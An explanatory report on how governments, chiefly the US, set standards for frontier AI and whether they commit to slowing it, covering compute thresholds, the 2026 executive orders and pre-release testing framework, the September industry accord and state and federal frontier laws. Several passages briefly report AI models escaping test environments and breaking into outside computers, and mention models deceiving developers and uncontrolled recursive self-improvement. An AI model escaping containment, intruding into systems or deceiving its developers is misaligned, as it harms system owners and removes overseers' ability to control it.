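# How national governments set standards for AI development and whether they limit its pace

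## What is a national AI standard, and what is a pacing commitment?

Governments began to write rules specifically for general-purpose AI models in 2023, about a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The strictest apply to frontier models, which are general-purpose models among the most capable at the time. Few companies can afford to build one. The same model can write software, answer medical questions and look for weaknesses in a computer network, so a government worried about any of those uses has a reason to examine the model itself as well as the products other firms build with it.

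A national standard is a published requirement, set or adopted by a national government or the European Union, against which somebody can check a developer's conduct or its model. A pacing commitment is a government's undertaking to slow, cap, pause or stop AI development, either immediately or when a stated condition is met. A government can set strict standards without wanting less AI or wanting it later. In its guidelines for providers of general-purpose models, the European Commission (2025) encourages companies to cooperate informally with its AI Office while they are training a model, partly so that the model reaches the market on time. A demanding standard may delay a model while the developer tests it, but that delay is a side effect and ends when the tests are done. A government could also order a halt without having written a standard.

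### A scale of government action

Governments act on AI developers with very different degrees of force. The table runs from the weakest kind of action to the strongest.

| Kind of action | Whom it binds | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement of position | Nobody outside government | Journalists, legislators, voters | Criticism |
| Voluntary commitment | Companies that choose to make it, in honour only | The company, or testers it lets in | No legal penalty; some loss of reputation |
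| Technical standard | Companies that adopt it, or that a law or contract obliges to meet it | The company or an auditor | Nothing, unless a law or contract stands behind it |
| Binding duty to report or test | Every developer within the law's scope | A regulator, often from the developer's own documents | Fines or orders to fix the problem |
| Release gate | Developers that want to offer a covered model | An authority, before release | The model stays off the market; releasing it anyway brings penalties |
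| Limit on development itself | Anyone who trains or runs a covered model, even in private | Inspectors with access to data centres, chips or records | An order to stop, with penalties behind it |

A document's title is a poor guide to its place on this scale. The executive order that President Donald Trump signed on 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), binds only federal agencies, to which it gives tasks and deadlines. It opens with a statement of position ("we refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation"). For developers, it offers a voluntary framework under which a company can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. A company that declines breaks no rule in the order, though one that depends on the government for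 contracts or export permission may not feel free to decline.

Technical standards are harder to classify, because their force depends on whether a law gives them legal effect. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes AI standards that companies may use or ignore. European "harmonised standards" are also optional, but a developer that meets one is legally presumed to have met the corresponding duty in the EU's AI Act. Until such standards exist, the European Commission accepts following a code of practice as a way to show compliance, though this carries no legal presumption. A developer that does not adopt the code must demonstrate compliance by other means and can expect more requests for information.

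A binding duty needs a legal basis that lasts and a regulator able to enforce it. Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, used an older statute, the Defense Production Act, to impose duties on companies directly. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), developers of very large models had to notify the government of their plans and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harm. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which ended those duties. The EU's duties are set by legislation, so they are harder to undo, but they took effect in August 2025, a year before the Commission could fine anyone for ignoring them.

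A release gate requires a developer to get a regulator's approval before releasing a model, whereas a duty to test requires it only to run the tests and file the results, and lets it decide when to release. The Commission's power to recall a model is not a gate either, because the model is already in use when the power is exercised.

Section 3 of Trump's June order ends by stating that nothing in that section authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for the development, publication, release or distribution of new models. This wording covers limits on development as well as approval requirements before release. However, it applies only to section 3, and a later clause preserves whatever authority other laws already give an agency.

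A pacing commitment can fall at any level of the scale. A president's declaration of support for a pause is a pacing commitment, though it has no more force than any other statement of position. A statute that capped the size of training runs and provided inspectors to enforce the cap would also be a pacing commitment.

### Training compute, and how to work it out

A law on frontier models has to define which models it covers, and many laws do so by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation. Training compute is different from a computer's speed, which is the number of operations it performs per second. Heim and Koessler give the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second. Running at that speed for a week, the chip would perform about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP.

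For most language models there is a simple rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model. Tokens are the pieces of text it trains on, typically short words or parts of longer ones. The six is the approximate number of operations that training requires per parameter for each token. The model uses about two of these, a multiplication and an addition, to make its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token, and for those models the calculation includes only the parameters in use.

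Suppose a developer trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

At 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, this model is above the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 and below the 10^26 threshold in Biden's order. To reach 10^26, the developer would have to train the same model on about 42 trillion tokens. A training run of 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP would occupy 10,000 A100 chips for about 19 weeks at full theoretical speed, and for longer in practice, since no real run keeps its chips fully busy. Regulators can therefore estimate a model's training compute by tracking chip use or by calculating from its architecture. The law firm BCLP describes both methods, which are in the Commission's guidelines, in *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline*.

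Sources differ on whether to count the further rounds of training that developers use to refine a model after the main training run, or pre-training. Heim and Koessler would leave these out, because in 2024 they usually added about 1% to total compute and because developers repeat them so often that constant re-measurement would be impractical. A recital in the AI Act points to counting them. Developers have since moved much more of their compute into these later stages, which weakens the case for ignoring them. Small additions can also matter a great deal. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can raise a model's abilities as much as using 5 to 20 times the training compute would. At the bottom of that range, the example model would perform like one trained with 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP but still count as below 10^26.

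Training compute is a rough measure, used mainly because it is available early. A developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test, and a cloud provider can confirm the figure without seeing anything secret about the model. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that compute is even further removed from actual risk than capabilities are, and that it should not feed directly into high-stakes decisions. Heim and Koessler largely agree. They want compute to serve as a first filter for choosing which models to test, with decisions about what happens next based on the test results. Even as a filter, a fixed compute threshold becomes less informative as training methods improve.

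Trump's June order uses a capability threshold instead. The director of the National Security Agency decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model" using a classified test of its hacking ability. Such a test measures the danger more directly than training compute does, but developers can't check the result for themselves as they can with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

### Training, internal use and release

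A government that wants to slow AI has to decide whether to slow training, internal use, or release. Training produces the model. Internal use comes next, when the developer's own staff use the model within the company, before or without any public release. Release makes the model available to others, often in stages, from a few trusted partners to paying customers or, for some models, to anyone who wants to download it.

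Most existing rules are tied to release, as product law generally is. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked* explains that, under the AI Act, a general-purpose model is on the EU market once a provider first makes it available there in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free. The 30-day window in Trump's June order is also counted back from a release.

Whether a rule should apply at release depends on the danger. Holding back a model's release addresses much of the risk that criminals will use it to break into computer systems. Other dangers arise inside the company. One is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. A company could continue this process without releasing any of the models. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, has written that he finds it hard to imagine humanity keeping control over "fully unconstrained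 recursive self-improvement", as Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. A cap on training would limit recursive self-improvement, at least in part, but would not affect models that already exist.

### Limits that apply now and limits that wait for an event

Some limits are unconditional. "No company may train a model with more than 10^27 FLOP before 2029" would apply from the day it became law, whatever anyone discovered in the meantime. The compute threshold defines which training runs are banned and doesn't trigger the ban. Senator Bernie Sanders asked for a limit of this kind in early December 2026, when he called for Congress to pause advanced AI.

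A conditional limit takes effect only if a certain event occurs. For example, a government might agree to stop training runs if a test showed that a model could copy itself to outside computers and resist removal. Because a conditional limit requires no immediate restrictions, it is easier to agree to, but also easier to promise without intending to follow through. To have any force, it must name the triggering event, the body that measures it, the official who declares that it has happened, the activity that then stops, and the conditions for starting again. If the trigger is "unacceptable risk" and nobody is responsible for determining when that risk exists, the government has only stated a position.

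A limit triggered by a model's abilities can take effect only after someone has trained a model with those abilities. It can still prevent the model's release, its internal use or the next training run. A trigger based on training compute gives earlier warning, but compute is a weaker indicator of danger. A government can also make its commitment depend on another country's conduct, but then each country may wait for the other to act.

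### The pacing problem and Collingridge's dilemma

"Pacing" has an older meaning in the study of technology law, where the "pacing problem" is law falling behind technology. The phrase does not refer to a proposal to slow anything. Marchant (2011), in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law*, describes technologies that develop ever faster while legislatures are gridlocked and regulations grow more rigid with age. Some activities then fall under obsolete rules, and others under no meaningful rules.

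A pacing commitment would close the gap between technology and regulation by slowing the technology. Marchant would rather make the rules faster. In *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem*, he defends soft law for AI as perhaps "the worst form of governance, except for all the others". Soft law consists of codes, guidelines and similar instruments that no court enforces, so on the scale above, he accepts less force in return for speed.

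In his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*, David Collingridge of Aston University argued that even a quick and willing government faces a dilemma. While a technology is young, it is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify changing it. By the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow", as Genus and Stirling quote him in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. His example was the car. In 1908 a government could easily have changed how people built and used cars, but it could not have foreseen air pollution or the problems with leaded petrol. Later governments knew about both, but by then changing the car meant changing the many other things that depended on it.

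Collingridge thought early prediction hopeless, so he looked for ways to make late correction easier. He considered a decision good if its mistakes would come to light quickly and be easy to correct. Genus and Stirling list several of his remedies, including keeping alternatives open and preferring many small installations to a few large ones that need specialised and expensive infrastructure. Frontier AI does badly on the last of these because it relies on a small number of enormous data centres.

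The philosopher Marvin Croy identifies a problem with this in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (1996). Keeping a technology easy to correct costs money, and Croy asks how anyone could know how much to spend. If nobody in 1908 could foresee smog, nobody could have worked out how much to spend on monitoring the air. He adds that when time is short, as in the race to the moon or the rush to be first in a market, a less flexible course can be just as reasonable. He responds to the problem by arguing that most technologies fall somewhere between total ignorance and knowledge that comes too late, and that slow development can be justified where experience allows people to predict a danger reliably.

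Croy's argument seems stronger, and it matters for choosing between the two kinds of limit. An unconditional limit accepts a certain loss today because of an uncertain prediction. A conditional limit is closer to what Collingridge wanted, because the government prepares the means of stopping while stopping is still easy, then waits for evidence. But someone has to choose the trigger in advance, which requires some ability to predict which harm is coming and what its first signs will be.

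### When the US government writes "super intelligence"

Superintelligence, written as one word, usually means AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental work. Since 29 September 2026, the US executive branch has used "Super Intelligence", or SI, for AI of every kind. Trump's Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), directs agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with the new term in correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents.

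The executive order has had little legal effect so far. According to the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), existing statutes, regulations and contracts keep their wording, and the order takes its definition of super intelligence from federal law's existing definition of artificial intelligence. The president's science adviser is to propose a new statutory definition, which would need an act of Congress.

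The effect on readers is larger. The White House now calls its 2025 AI Action Plan the "SI Action Plan" on its page *Lead the World in SI*, although the plan concerned AI in general. A federal Super Intelligence Task Force has issued guidance on corporate compliance, which also concerns AI as companies use it today. Usage is inconsistent too. Giella found both terms side by side on the websites of the State and Energy departments, and California's governor has ordered state agencies to keep writing "artificial intelligence".

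Differing definitions are most likely to cause confusion when someone proposes a limit. Along with his proposed pause, Sanders asked Congress to ban superintelligence, using the word in its usual sense. Trump's order defines "super intelligence" as any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set, so a ban using that definition would cover software that recommends films.

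## What does the US executive branch ask of AI developers?

The executive branch asks developers to show it their most capable models before release, let the Commerce Department test them, and follow a one-page safety accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026. No executive order now in force requires an American developer to report a training run or hand over a model for testing. Companies may legally refuse all of these requests, though critics doubt that they can do so without putting themselves at risk.

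### From a reporting duty to a request

Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, was stricter on paper but still light regulation. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, counts only two main categories of rules in the order, one for AI companies and one for cloud companies. Developers had to supply information and could then release what they liked.

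Trump revoked the order in January 2025. On 23 January he signed Executive Order 14179, telling senior officials to end the Biden administration's measures for regulating advanced models (Klare 2026, *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*). The AI Action Plan of July 2025 described a race for "global dominance" in AI, mainly against China, which the United States would win by removing "unnecessary regulatory barriers". The plan's priorities still included model evaluations, national security assessments and biosecurity, according to AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, a summary in a database of AI policy documents. That month Trump also ordered agencies not to use models with "ideological biases", in effect setting a condition on selling to the government. In December 2025 he signed an order against state AI laws.

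The administration changed course in spring 2026. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding flaws in existing software that criminals or foreign governments could have used it to break into sensitive systems. Trump was due to sign an order on frontier models on 21 May but called it off hours beforehand. The lobbying firm BGR, in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), repeats reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, had raised concerns. *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (binarybreakaway, 2026) quotes Trump as saying that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead". He signed a version on 2 June as Executive Order 14409. BGR calls it scaled back, but Lennett, in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026), calls it nearly identical to the May draft.

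Four days later Trump issued a national security memorandum on the government's own use of AI. According to Klare, it directs military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster, test it rigorously, and not use it for unauthorised or unlawful surveillance of US citizens. For developers, the important provision lets the government end contracts with suppliers that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" at odds with administration policy.

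This provision arose from a dispute in February, when Anthropic insisted during contract talks that the Pentagon not use its model Claude to govern autonomous weapons or conduct mass surveillance of citizens. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replied that only the Pentagon could set such rules, and declared the company a "supply chain risk", which largely shut it out of federal contracts. Anthropic and the government are now in court over this. Under the memorandum, developers should not set their own limits on how the government uses their models, at least if they want its business.

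### How the pre-release framework works

The June order gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers. The agencies finished on time, at the start of August, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The White House did not publish the framework. Outsiders know about it from the text of the order and from people who attended the briefings.

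A developer first asks whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using the classified hacking test. The director consults the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of the cybersecurity agency CISA and others in the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department). A model that could help somebody make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not qualify under that test.

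The finished framework seems to be broader than the order in one way and narrower in another. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing people briefed at the White House, reports that the framework covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. It does not clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risk", and the second phrase could include biological weapons. The framework excludes open models, which anyone can download and run. This exclusion is odd if the worry is hacking, because a developer cannot take back an open model once people have copied it. It fits better with the Action Plan's support for open-source AI.

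Once the NSA has designated a model, the government's window of up to 30 days can open. The window ends when the model is released to the "trusted partners", who get it before the public. If a company plans to give a model to its partners on 1 March 2027, for example, the window would open no earlier than 30 January. The public release would follow after 1 March, and because the order doesn't limit how long the partners' stage may last, the whole delay could be well over 30 days.

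Axios reports that officials have encouraged companies to hand over models as close to public release as possible. The government then tests a model very similar to the one customers will use, but if the test finds a problem, the developer has little time to fix it, and its own staff may have been using the model for months.

Several agencies review the model, and no single office is in charge. Only a limited number of government employees may use the model, which stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who has opened it. The order also requires protections for the developer's intellectual property and safeguards against insiders. These precautions matter to a company because anyone who stole the model's files would have the product of a very expensive training run.

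The window is meant for strengthening cyber defenses as well as for testing. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the fact sheet issued with the order, describes early access as a way for trusted partners to strengthen cybersecurity. The order also sets up a clearinghouse in which government and industry look for software vulnerabilities and distribute patches, and it names rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among those that could get help. Defenders would use the new model to find and close holes in their own systems before attackers had the same model. The delay therefore has a purpose whatever the test results are, which explains why the order has a classified threshold for which models enter the process but no second threshold that a model must stay below to be released.

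In return, the developer learns whether its model is covered, receives the government's assessments "as appropriate", and helps choose the trusted partners, but it gets no certificate. The order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, so even a company that cooperates fully cannot sue to hold officials to the 30 days.

### What the government keeps to itself

According to Axios, the threshold and the hacking test are both classified, and officials share the threshold with developers and researchers only at their discretion. The order does not classify the framework, and policymakers had expected to read it, but a White House official told Axios that the administration was not going to "broadcast" things to everyone merely because they were unclassified. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished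 on 10 September.

News reports differ on whether companies agreed to the arrangement. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the companies at the August briefing did. The White House announced no agreements after that meeting, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Both accounts can be true if the companies agreed in private.

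This secrecy hurts smaller developers the most. Large laboratories that attended the briefing know what the government expects. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* pointed out on the day of the meeting that companies that were absent would have to decide whether to join a programme without knowing its terms. Allied governments have a related problem, because nobody has said publicly whether any of them could be a trusted partner.

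### The Joint Commitment of 29 September 2026

Over the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta disclosed that their models had reached outside systems during tests. On 29 September, Trump met industry leaders at the White House, where they signed an accord. It is called both the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, and has one page of text and one of signatures. Trump signed it with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Elon Musk for xAI, now part of SpaceX. Microsoft, which had agreed in May to let the Commerce Department test its models, did not sign.

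The companies undertook to build what the text calls four layers of controls and auditing. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, gives the fullest account of them:

1. The company sets up internal controls to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether a model does what its developer intends) during training and deployment. The controls cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and the company should ensure that its models do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
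2. An internal team checks that the controls are working and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the whole arrangement, receives the reports of the internal team and the auditors, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

This goes further than the June framework in one respect, because it applies while a model is in training, when the public has no access to it. Some of the summer's incidents happened at a similarly private stage, during testing. But the outside auditor judges whether the controls work, and the company designs them, so a developer could pass with undemanding controls that functioned properly. The audit's value also depends heavily on how much of the company's unpublished data the auditor may see. The signatories agreed to meet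 regularly to work out standards and best practices, which could in time give auditors a common measure. Two weeks after the signing, *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) still described the document as charting a path toward a standard for self-regulation. None of the accord's four steps concerns how fast a company develops its models.

The accord carries no penalty for companies that break it, though Trump called it "morally binding". According to the text quoted by Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time. Trump also said that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise", and that within days, after consulting the industry, he would name someone to oversee the accord.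 These people could embarrass a company that broke its word, but they could not fine it unless Congress or an existing law gave them the power.

When reporters asked about models that cause harm, Trump said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would deal with them. Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that he left out the Federal Trade Commission, which can pursue companies for deceiving the public. The agencies Trump named would mostly look for people who misuse a model, but an accord on developers' conduct also needs someone to monitor the developers.

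### The Commerce Department's testing centre

The government was testing frontier models well before the June order. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the US AI Safety Institute under Biden, does this testing. It is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. In 2024 it published guidelines on how developers could keep people from misusing their models, which the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024) lists among that administration's achievements. That August it signed testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to an article on longform.social, the institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest "potential safety improvements" to both companies.

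The Trump administration removed "safety" from the name of the body now called CAISI but kept its testing role. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to AI Law Wiki (2026), its evaluators may examine these companies' models before release for national security risks and capabilities, in classified settings if necessary. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change from the administration's earlier policy of putting rapid innovation first. The agreements cover more than the June order's benchmark, which measures only cyber capabilities.

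CAISI tests only the models that companies agree to show it, and it cannot delay a release. Its formal role in the June framework is also small. Treasury, the NSA and CISA led the design, and the Commerce Department, acting through the director of NIST, was one of several bodies they had to consult. The order does not list NIST among those the NSA's director is to consult when deciding whether a model is covered. CAISI may matter more in practice, since Semafor reported that the framework would probably mirror the evaluations already under way.

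The Institute for Progress, a think tank that supports the centre, has recommended that Congress increase the centre's funding to at least $84 million a year and give it the authority to advise senior officials and frontier companies directly.

### Why voluntary, and what critics answer

The administration's main argument is about competition. According to its June fact sheet, the private sector leads the world in AI, and the government should be its partner and see that the "best and safest tech" reaches users rapidly. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, thinks the race itself pushes developers into unsafe decisions, and that legal liability and regulation are needed to change it. Competition is a good reason to avoid long delays, but a weaker one to avoid duties that cause hardly any delay, such as Biden's reporting rule, which need not have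 held up a training run.

Trump also argues that outsiders can't do the job. Duball quotes him telling reporters after the accord, "It's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models." If so, that also counts against the accord's own outside auditors. But CAISI has been evaluating these models since the Biden years. The argument has some force against a regulator that would have to judge a company's whole safety programme, which is harder than measuring how well one model hacks.

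The framework is also voluntary for a legal reason, which the administration mentions less. An analysis in Just Security argues that Trump could not lawfully have created a mandatory licence in June by executive order alone, and that courts would have stopped him. On this view, he needed either an existing statute, which the order does not rely on, or a new one from Congress.

Free-market critics think even voluntary vetting goes too far. AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* warns that government review slows innovation and can become a barrier that protects established companies from new ones. It favors letting industry standards emerge from experience. The administration can answer that its order explicitly rules out licensing and that the framework exempts many companies with less advanced systems. That exemption is not very reassuring, because a young company that catches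 up with the leaders will face a review process that its rivals helped draft and that it has never been allowed to read.

The most widely supported criticism is that the system is voluntary in name only. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls it a de facto involuntary preapproval regime, and the left-leaning Center for American Progress reaches much the same conclusion. Both point to June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two models and OpenAI then limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The administration replies that the order disclaims any licensing requirement. That is true of the order, but the disclaimer doesn't affect export controls, which come from other laws. The critics seem right that a company watching these events would hesitate to decline a request. Still,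 both episodes happened before the agencies had finished the framework, so they show more about how the administration acts without a settled procedure than about how the procedure works.

The secrecy of the process matters more if it is a licence in practice. The Center for American Progress imagines officials naming the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election but not its Democratic counterpart, or holding back one company's model while approving a rival's in which the president's family had invested. It offers no evidence that anything like this has happened. The administration says it is "not in the business of picking winners and losers". It has a fair reason to keep the benchmark secret, because publishing a hacking test would help developers train their models to pass it and might also help attackers. That reason doesn't apply to the rules for choosing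 partners or the grounds for refusing a release.

Other critics find the September accord too weak. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, objected to putting "so much faith in self-policing" after the summer's hacking incidents, and Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already doing, or had already promised, some of what they agreed to. The signatories say more will follow, and Zuckerberg and Amodei each called the accord "a start". Sacks sounded more satisfied. He wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reads his post as a declaration of mission accomplished.

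The Center for American Progress wants the government to keep its power over model releases. It accepts that the action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate and that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model quickly. It asks Congress to grant that power openly and for a limited time, with mandatory disclosure, judicial review and the option of a congressional override.

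## Why is there no US safety standard in federal law?

Congress has never passed a law that sets safety requirements for frontier models. In June 2026, the law firm Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), which covers selected AI bills, listed only one that had become law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025. That act deals with intimate images published without the subject's consent, including AI-generated ones.

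Politicians in both parties say they want "one federal standard" for AI, but some mean a national safety rule and others mean a law that stops states from making rules, whether or not Congress makes any itself. Overriding state law with federal law is called preemption, and much of the argument in Congress is about how much safety regulation would be a fair exchange for it.

### Preemption, by order and by statute

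The Trump administration has mostly wanted to stop states from regulating AI. A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, so Trump's order of December 2025 puts pressure on the states instead. It told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, told the Commerce Department to list the state laws it found too burdensome, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with such laws. Congress had already declined to block state laws itself when the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

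The December order also called on White House advisers to propose legislation, and the administration published its legislative framework, a short set of nonbinding recommendations, in March 2026. It recommends that Congress preempt state laws that unduly burden AI and bar states from regulating AI development, which it treats as an interstate matter that affects national security. States would keep their general laws on fraud and child protection and would still control their own use of AI. The framework is a federal standard almost entirely in the second sense, because it advises against a new federal AI regulator and proposes no duty on frontier developers to test their models.

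The case for preemption is that a developer trains one model and offers it in every state, so the strictest state can end up setting the rule for all of them, and a small company may have to follow fifty sets of state laws. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, want a national rule partly for this reason. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) quotes one of their co-sponsors, Scott Peters, as preferring uniform standards to "a fifty-state patchwork".

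Opponents of preempting state AI laws think Congress would remove working rules and then fail to keep its own up to date. Brad Carson, who runs the safety advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) that preemption would turn "the current floor on state AI legislation" into a federal ceiling. He pointed out that states have acted on technology for two decades while Congress stalled. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, another such group, argued that a national standard should protect at least as much as the state laws it preempts.

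For frontier models, the opponents currently have the better argument. The patchwork is a serious problem when states' laws contradict one another, but the states that regulate frontier developers have largely copied one another.

### What California and New York require

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both cover developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and put the heaviest duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish and follow a safety plan. The plan explains how the company decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe. SB 53 defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.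 The table compares the two laws with the federal draft that Trahan and Obernolte released in June 2026.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Federal draft, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million per day |
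| Outside audit | Not required | Not required | Required, by a licensed auditor |
| Status in early December 2026 | In force | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Replaced by a narrower bill in July |

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has also enacted a frontier law. The institute, which opposed federal vetting of models, calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. New York's legislature originally went further and voted to ban the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban, so neither state's law prohibits releasing such a model.

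*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, describes the reasoning behind California's SB 53. Governments risk entrenching bad rules if they regulate too early and leaving people exposed if they wait. California therefore lets companies design their own precautions, requires them to disclose the evidence, and gives officials the means to check it. Checking is the weak part so far. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) observes that state laws require developers to report incidents but do not specify what investigation follows or what evidence the company must keep. A regulator could receive a report on time and be unable to tell whether it was accurate.

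SB 53 also defines incidents narrowly. As enacted, it counts a loss of control over a model only if somebody dies or suffers bodily injury. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment and broke into another company's computers. An event like that might not meet the definition, although a separate clause covers models that deceive their developer in ways that raise catastrophic risk. Ziosi lists incident reporting among the things California still has to improve.

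California may soon require much more. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) describes an expert report that Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned, which proposes that state-licensed auditors continuously oversee the largest laboratories. Developers would have to prove that they could shut a model down, and the state could order them to do so. If California adopted this proposal and other states did not, the patchwork argument would be much stronger.

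### Trahan and Obernolte's exchange

Trahan and Obernolte proposed a federal standard in their discussion draft of 4 June, the Great American AI Act. It would have applied the main duties in the state laws nationwide and added outside audits. In return, it would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, states would have kept their laws on the use and deployment of AI, and state attorneys general could have gone to court to enforce the federal rules.

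The people who wrote the draft said it would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. Roll Call noted that the text did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. The bargain was also a slightly odd way to fix the patchwork of state laws, since it would have displaced the laws on which states mostly agree and left in place those on hiring software, chatbots and other uses, where they differ more.

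In July the sponsors separated the frontier provisions from the rest and introduced them as the FRONTIER Act. The text, U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, counting fine-tuning and other later training, and sorts their developers by size:

- A "large" developer has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years and earned more than $50 million. It must publish a safety plan, follow it, and pay an independent auditor to check every year that it has done so.
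- A "very large" developer has spent at least $10 billion and earned more than $5 billion over the same period. It also faces an assessment of whether the plan is good enough, by an organisation that the Commerce Department licenses.

The second check matters more, because a company could pass the first with an undemanding plan, as it could under the September accord. The size test is also an improvement, because it covers laboratories that spend heavily before they have much to sell, which a $500 million revenue test would miss. A laboratory with billions in funding and no revenue would still be exempt. The safety plan must cover decisions about internal use as well as release, and the bill counts any loss of control over a model as a reportable incident, even if nobody is hurt.

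Under the bill, assessors would have to estimate the chance that a model causes a catastrophe, which nobody can currently do to within a factor of ten. Precautions are acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is. Suppose an assessor expects benefits worth $200 billion and fears a disaster costing $50 trillion. If the chance of disaster is 1%, the expected loss is $500 billion and the model fails. If the chance is 0.1%, the expected loss is $50 billion and it passes. Assessors can lose their licences if models they approved turn out to be inadequately protected, which gives them a reason to be careful but doesn't make the probability easier to estimate.

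A smaller flaw is that the Commerce Department could raise the compute threshold, but only Congress could lower it as training methods improve.

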